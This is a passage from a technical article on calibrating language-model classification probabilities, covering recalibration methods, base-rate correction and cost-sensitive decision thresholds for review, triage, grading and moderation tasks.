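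The fitted curves transferred poorly. Isotonic regression fitted to Qwen3 4B on a set of school mathematics problems raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems by 0.458. For Llama, a curve fitted to the easier problems lowered ECE on the harder ones by 0.209, but a curve fitted to the harder problems raised ECE on the easier ones by 0.189. Shen likewise found that fitting a temperature for each model and task gave an average ECE of 0.072, compared with 0.155 for one temperature per task and 0.157 for a single temperature throughout. The calibration therefore needs to be refitted for each new model version.

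With three or more labels, recalibrating only the top label's confidence leaves the other probabilities uncorrected. *When to Act* (2026), about robots that predict what a person intends to do, lowered ECE to 0.039 this way. It reported no Brier score or log loss for the method, because both metrics need a probability for every label.

### Why the number of distinct values does not grow

Recalibration applies the same function to every s, so two emails with s = 0.95 still tie afterwards. If the function is strictly increasing, different values also stay different and keep their order, so the class AUC and the possible thresholds on s don't change. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, which is why dividing GPT-4o mini's log odds by 4 helped only with a fixed set of thresholds. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever a is positive.

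Isotonic regression can reduce the number of distinct confidence levels because it merges groups. In Shen's tests, it cut the average number of levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one, while Platt scaling kept every level.

A Platt fit can also reverse the ranking if a is negative. This happened to Ma and colleagues with Qwen3 4B's P(True) on one dataset, where a was −0.30. ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032, so checking ECE alone would have missed the reversal. The sign of a is worth checking before using a fit.

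Recalibration can change how answers rank by confidence without changing how they rank by s. In the rare-class example, every answer had 95% confidence, so confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones. After the Platt fit on class probability, the "yes" answers have a confidence of 0.60 and the "no" answers 0.97. There are still only two values of s, but confidence now has two values instead of one, and its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Confidence improves because the pooled version did not take into account the label.

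A fit on class probability can also change which label is more probable. With the same a and b, "yes, 55%" becomes a 20% probability of the positive class. If the fit is sound, the corrected probability is then a better guide than the model's original answer.

### Recalibrating a probability nobody can see

Temperature scaling can be fitted without knowing the probabilities themselves. Plaud and colleagues fit T to class probabilities using one threshold query per labelled case. Each query adds a constant to the positive label's score to test whether s reaches a threshold t. Temperature scaling preserves order, so s reaches t exactly when the corrected s′ reaches the corrected t′. Each reply therefore contributes to an estimate of the log loss at every candidate temperature, and the program can compare temperatures without further calls.

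They tried this method on four open models from 2024 with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, using 1,024 questions for each fit. It recovered over 98% of the improvement in log loss that temperature scaling gives when the probabilities are visible. Reconstructing each hidden probability before fitting required five or six calls per question to do about as well. The method extends to other smooth increasing functions, so it could also fit b.

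The fitted temperature T changes the constant that the program adds to the positive label's score for new cases. The corrected probability is at least t when logit(s) ≥ T · logit(t), so the constant becomes −T · logit(t). A spam filter with T = 2 and a threshold of 0.95 would add −5.89 instead of −2.94, and would delete an email only if the model's original probability of spam was at least 0.997.

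### Training an estimator

If the weights are available, a trained estimator can use more of the model's internal activity than a curve fitted to one number, and so can improve the ranking as well as the calibration.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbPlug*, trained a small network to predict whether a "Yes" or "No" from Qwen3-8B is correct. The network takes the model's activations at the answer token in all 36 layers as input, and the model stays unchanged. After training on text-message spam, the network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.013 on other text messages and between 0.041 and 0.158 on four tasks it was not trained on. Its average ECE over the five tasks was 0.081, compared with 0.098 for an earlier trained estimator.

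The network predicts whether the model's answer is correct, so its output must be converted into a class probability. But the network can still treat "yes" and "no" answers differently, because the activity it reads probably reveals which one the model gave. The calibration test omits a less computationally demanding method, a Platt fit to the ordinary token probabilities using the same labelled messages. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the good calibration required a network.

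In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a classification layer to Llama 3.1 8B to predict the class directly, and trained it together with parts of the model. They also trained the model to write explanations. Training for classification alone had eventually reduced the model's text to gibberish.

The new probabilities had an AUC of 0.859 for predicting from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days, compared with 0.660 for the original model's written probabilities. Their AUC for judging whether a study's abstract supported a claim was 0.946, compared with 0.903. An order-preserving recalibration curve could not have produced these gains. However, a much smaller conventional network trained on the same 34,759 notes reached 0.858 on the 30-day task, so a language model may be unnecessary when there are that many labels. Yoon and colleagues measured ranking,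 not calibration, so the new probabilities might still need a Platt fit.

### When the base rate changes

When the base rate moves from π to π′, calibrated class probabilities need a correction, which Bayes' rule gives:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

This adds logit(π′) − logit(π) to the log-odds of every case. It is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b equal to that difference, so b needs no fitting.

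In the rare-class example, 6% of cases were positive, and the recalibrated probabilities were 0.60 after a "yes" and 0.032 after a "no". Suppose a clinic uses the same model on a group of patients, 20% of whom have the condition. The overall odds of the condition rise from 0.0638 to 0.25, a factor of 3.92, so the odds after each answer rise by the same factor. The probability of the condition is now 0.85 after a "yes" and 0.11 after a "no".

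Confidence in "yes" answers rises from 0.60 to 0.85, and confidence in "no" answers falls from 0.97 to 0.89. A single curve for pooled confidence can't make both changes, so the correction has to use the class probability.

The same formula corrects probabilities fitted on artificially balanced data. Suppose half the labelled examples are spam but only 5% of real email is. A fitted probability of 0.80 has odds of 4. Multiplying by 0.0526 (0.05/0.95) gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of 0.17.

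The correction assumes that s was calibrated at the old base rate and that only the proportion of positive cases has changed. Positive cases must get the same distribution of scores as before, and so must negative cases. This assumption is plausible if a clinic sees more patients with the same disease. It fails if spam becomes more common because spammers have invented a kind that the model doesn't recognize.

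Under the same assumption, unlabelled cases are enough to estimate the new base rate. With F for the false-alarm rate and M for the miss rate, the base rate is

π′ = (share answered "yes" − F) / (1 − M − F).

In the example, F = 20/940 = 0.021 and M = 30/60 = 0.50. If the model answers "yes" for 11.7% of the clinic's patients, π′ is 0.20. But a change in how the clinic words its notes could also raise the share of "yes" answers, and the formula would then overestimate how common the disease is. Labelling a few dozen of the clinic's own cases would help to distinguish such a change from a real rise in disease.

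## Which number a classification task needs

A program uses a model's number to decide, for example, which emails to delete, which answers to check or how many patients to expect. Comparing the expected loss of each option shows which number the decision depends on.

### Flagging cases when errors have different costs

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision for the same case. If a program flags a case with class probability s, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − s, so the expected cost is (1 − s) · C_FP. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of s · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − s) · C_FP < s · C_FN, which rearranges to

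s > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold in a slightly more general form. The threshold is 0.5 when the two errors cost the same, and 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. With the 0.1 threshold, a reply of "no, 85%" converts to s = 0.15, so the program should flag the case even though the model answered "no". If a false alarm costs 1, the average cost is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for ignoring the case and 0.85 for flagging it. For "no, 95%", these costs are 0.45 and 0.95, so the program should leave the case alone.

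The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a card payment earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing a payment is worth $20 if it is fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it is legitimate. For a $1,000 payment, C_FP is $20 + $20 = $40 and C_FN is $1,000 + $20 = $1,020, so the bank should refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 4%. For a $10 payment, the threshold is 40%. The bank needs the probability of fraud to apply these thresholds, even if a model is right to answer "legitimate" to both payments.

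All this assumes that s is calibrated near the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee error rates when the probabilities are overconfident. One remedy is to recalibrate them. For classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme but in the right order, Elkan suggests keeping the scores and choosing the threshold that works best on labelled cases. Token probabilities often have the same fault.

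### Accepting answers or passing them to a person

Suppose every wrong answer costs C, whichever label it gives, and a review by a person costs d and always finds the right label. Accepting an answer has an expected cost of (1 − c) · C, so the program should accept it when

c > 1 − d/C.

This formula does not include the chosen label, so answer confidence is enough. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes with C = 1, accepting "yes" when s is above 1 − d, accepting "no" when s is below d, and abstaining otherwise.

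The label can still help if "yes" and "no" answers with the same confidence have different error rates. In the rare-class example, all 1,000 answers had 95% confidence, but 20 of the 50 "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 30 of the 950 "no" answers. With C = 1 and d = 0.1, the rule accepts every answer, for a total loss of 50. Reviewing only the "yes" answers would add a loss of 5 for the reviews but leave only 30 errors, for a total loss of 35.

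When the two errors have different costs, the program compares three options: acting on "yes", with an expected cost of (1 − s) · C_FP; acting on "no", with an expected cost of s · C_FN; and requesting a review, with a cost of d. "Yes" has a lower expected cost than a review when s > 1 − d/C_FP, and "no" does when s < d/C_FN. With the table's values of C_FP = 1, C_FN = 9 and d = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.056.

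| Reply | s | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4.95 | 0.50 | act on "yes" |
| no, 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.50 | review |
| no, 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | review |
| no, 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | act on "no" |

The program should accept a "yes" at 55% but review a "no" at 90%, so no single confidence threshold gives the right decisions. Answer confidence still works if the program applies a separate threshold to each label, but the program may also have to overrule the model. For example, if a review cost 0.8 instead of 0.5, the lowest-cost response to a "no" at 75% would be to act on "yes".

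Review is worthwhile only if d is less than C_FP · C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), which is 0.9 here (Hu, 2011, *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*). Above that limit, the two thresholds cross and the program should go back to the single threshold of 0.1. When the costs are unknown, the method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead searches for two thresholds that satisfy limits on how many cases go to review.

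Many teams have a fixed number of reviews rather than a price per review. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that if both errors cost the same, reviewing a case prevents min(s, 1 − s) errors on average, so reviewers should take the cases closest to 0.5. With unequal costs, the same reasoning gives an average saving of min(s · C_FN, (1 − s) · C_FP), which is largest at the cost threshold. If a false negative costs 9 and a false positive costs 1, reviewing "no, 90%" saves 0.90, while reviewing "no, 50%" saves only 0.50. Sending reviewers the least confident answers would then waste much of their time.

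These formulas assume that the reviewer is never wrong. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that physicians often missed errors in model outputs, so a review may save less than the formulas suggest.

### Ranking cases and counting them

A hospital that can phone only 50 patients should phone the 50 with the highest class probabilities. If it sorted by unconverted answer confidence, it would phone some of its safest patients, because the model can be very confident that a patient is safe. Only the order matters here, so the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. They do if the program multiplies them by the amount at stake. For example, a 4% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $40, which ranks above a 20% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $20. If the true chance of losing the $1,000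 is 1%, that expected loss is only $10, and the order should be reversed.

A program can estimate the number of positive cases by adding up the class probabilities of all cases, since a case with probability s of being positive contributes s positives on average. Suppose a model checks 100 emails for spam and gives a calibrated "no, 80%" for each. Adding up s gives 100 × 0.20 = 20, the expected number of spam emails. Counting the "yes" answers gives 0, and adding up the answer confidences gives 80, which is the expected number of right answers.

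In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos to compare several ways of counting. Experts had marked which of 19 values, such as security or achievement, each sentence appealed to. A set of small classifiers trained for the task gave a probability for every value.

| Method | Estimated total, compared with the experts |
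|---|---|
| Count labels, threshold 0.5 | 39% too low |
| Count labels, threshold chosen for the best F1 | 28% too high |
| Add up the raw probabilities | 14% too high |
| Add up the probabilities after Platt scaling | correct |

The F1 score ignores the cases a classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so it rewards generous flagging when positives are rare. The raw probabilities made the total 14% too high even though their ECE was low, at 0.012. The average value appeared in only about 3% of sentences, so overstating each probability by 0.4 percentage points was enough to cause that error. For this task, comparing totals, as in the rare-class example, is therefore a better check than ECE.

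A correct total doesn't guarantee correct comparisons between groups. With the Platt-scaled probabilities, differences between manifestos and news shrank to about two thirds of their true size, and differences between the nine source languages to about 37%. Yeste and Rosso explain that the fit is right on average for the whole collection, about 90% of which is news. If manifestos mention a value more often for reasons the classifier can't detect from a single sentence, their probabilities stay too low. Correcting each language's estimate with about 58 of its own labelled documents revealed 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for the best-matched label counts. With only about six documents per language, the correction did worse than counting labels.

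They also counted labels from Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 language model, and the totals ranged from 54% too low to 86% too high, depending on how they prompted or trained it. They did not collect probabilities from Gemma, so this test can't show whether adding up s would have done better. Estimating a single total may not require a model. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that a random labelled sample already gives an unbiased estimate, and that a classifier helps by narrowing the margin of error.

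### Open-ended answers

An open question has no fixed labels, so it has no class probability. The user can instead act on answer confidence, the chance that the given answer is right. The acceptance rule c > 1 − d/C still applies, where C is the loss from a wrong answer and d is the loss from replying "I don't know".

Developers can apply such a threshold outside the model or train the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of training came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. An outside threshold is also easier to change when the consequences of wrong answers or abstentions change.

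### More than two labels

If every mistake costs the same, a task with many labels needs only the top label and its confidence, because the expected cost of acting on a label depends only on that label's probability. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) set the cost of sending a support ticket to the wrong place at 5 and the cost of passing it to a person at 1, so the program should accept a label when its confidence is above 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. In seven of the eight conditions that used a prompted language model, the program accepted the label for none of the 1,000 tickets when it used the recalibrated confidence.

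A logistic regression on word frequencies did better. At a threshold of 0.80, it accepted 48.7% of the tickets, at an average cost of 0.556 per ticket. At 0.60, it accepted 70.5%, and the average cost fell to 0.472. The accuracies at the two thresholds imply that labels with confidence between 0.60 and 0.80 were right about 88% of the time. The classifier was underconfident in that range, so the theoretical threshold didn't give the lowest average cost.

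When some mistakes cost more than others, the program needs the whole distribution. Elkan's general rule is to choose the label i with the lowest expected cost,

Σⱼ P(j) · C(i, j),

where C(i, j) is the cost of acting on label i when j is true. Suppose a help desk has three queues, and sending a security incident to the wrong queue costs 20 while any other mistake costs 1.

| Ticket | Password | Hardware | Security | Expected cost of "password" | Expected cost of "security" |
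|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 7.62 | 0.62 |

A model that reports only its top label would output "password, 60%" for both tickets, but ticket B should go to the security team. "Hardware" never has the lowest expected loss in this example. Counting the tickets of each kind also requires a probability for every label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) favours keeping all the probabilities, rather than only the most likely category, for regression on categories that a language model has assigned.

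The calibration requirement gets harder to check as labels are added. Strictly, Elkan's rule needs the whole list of probabilities to be jointly calibrated, so among tickets with exactly ticket B's probabilities, 38% should be security incidents and 2% hardware problems. Gupta and Ramdas note that this becomes infeasible to verify with as few as four or five labels. Class-wise calibration is a weaker requirement that takes one label at a time, so that among all tickets with a 38% probability of "security", 38% are security incidents. A sensible evaluation checks this first for the labels with the most costly mistakes, and compares the expected cost of the program's decisions with their actual cost on labelled cases.

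### Grading, triage and moderation

Researchers in automated grading have measured answer confidence, which suits one of a teacher's decisions but not others. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether a student's answer met an item in the marking scheme. They defined confidence as the probability that the model's verdict was correct, and used it to decide which verdicts a teacher could accept without checking. This is the right quantity if awarding an undeserved point is as bad as withholding a deserved one.

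The confidence was not very useful. Averaged over models and datasets, written confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.235 for token probabilities. The best-calibrated model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average AUC of 0.668 for separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On one set of short science answers, a teacher who tolerated a 5% error rate could have accepted only 11.5% of the model's verdicts.

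Other decisions in grading need the class probability. Suppose a model answers "yes, 90%" for one item in a marking scheme and "no, 60%" for three others. Counting the "yes" verdicts gives the student 1 point. If the confidences are calibrated for each answer, the expected score is 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.1 points. A teacher who worries more about withholding deserved points than about awarding undeserved ones also needs separate thresholds for "yes" and "no". The ECE in this study pools both verdicts, so it can't show whether the converted probabilities would be good enough for either purpose.

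The scale could also cause errors in conversion. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for confidence from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. An answer of "no, 1" might express complete uncertainty, but rescaling and conversion turn it into s = 1, a certain "yes". Such low numbers were rare in their data.

#### Emergency triage

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked for the class probability directly. They gave models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5 descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each needed emergency care, without saying how bad each kind of error would be. In a separate call, they asked whether to send the patient to an emergency department. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is 1/11, or about 9%, so a patient with a 15% risk should be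 referred.

Answer confidence would be misleading here because the answer is advice, not a factual claim. A model could reasonably be 90% sure that this patient should go, and converting that confidence would give a risk of 90% instead of 15%.

The probabilities ranked patients very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for separating emergencies from other cases. The 64 emergencies among the 576 cases seem to be 16 variants each of only four patients. On a larger set with a broader definition of emergency, the models tested with high reasoning had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94. Most models were poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital use a modest sample of its own reviewed cases to choose each model's threshold.

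The comparison also included published decisions by ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, which caught about 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. When the prompt didn't state how to weigh the two errors, the other highlighted models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. Which is better depends on how bad a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary referral. If it is ten times as bad, the service's errors on these cases add up to about 384, in units of one unnecessary referral, and those of a model at the worse end of both ranges add up to about 182. If the two errors are equally bad, the service does better, at about 84 against 147. Stating the ratio in the prompt moved most models in the intended direction, but the Claude models moved less than they were asked to. A threshold on s gives the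 hospital more direct control.

#### Content moderation

In the moderation study, Hu recorded both the probability of "flag" and the confidence in the chosen option, and used the confidence to choose items for human review. When people reviewed the half with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B. For OLMo 2 7B, the error rate on the rest was still 24.7%, despite that model's low ECE.

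Hu weighs false alarms and misses in flagging by their costs and concludes that the choice of model sets the balance between them. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors cost the same, OLMo's average cost per item is 0.12 and Gemma's is 0.26. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, Gemma's average is lower, at 0.30 against OLMo's 0.36. But Hu takes each model's own verdict as final, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A platform that stores the probability of "flag" can change the balance by moving the threshold, without changing models.

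A classifier would have to recalibrate the model's raw probabilities before applying a decision threshold. On Hu's balanced items, if a missed positive is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag everything with a recalibrated probability above 1/11. For OLMo, whose best temperature was 2.7, that threshold corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.002. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a temperature of 9.0, it corresponds to about one in a billion.

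### Tasks and measures

In the table, "class AUC" compares positive cases with negative ones, and "correctness AUC" compares right answers with wrong ones.

| Task | Quantity needed | Calibration check | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag cases, with known error costs | s | class calibration near the cost threshold | class AUC |
| Accept or review answers, equal error costs | c | accuracy against confidence near the threshold, for each answer | correctness AUC |
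| Accept or review answers, unequal error costs | s, or c with the label and two thresholds | class calibration near both thresholds | class AUC, with average cost at each review rate |
| Sort cases by risk | s | none for the order alone; class calibration if the program multiplies risk by a stake | class AUC |
| Estimate the number of positives | s | sum of s against labelled positives, in each group | none needed |
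| Answer open questions or abstain | c | confidence calibration | correctness AUC |
| Choose among many labels, equal error costs | top label and its confidence | top-label calibration, or pooled if examples are few | correctness AUC |
| Choose among many labels, unequal error costs | a probability for every label | class-wise calibration, and expected against actual cost | AUC of each costly label against the rest |
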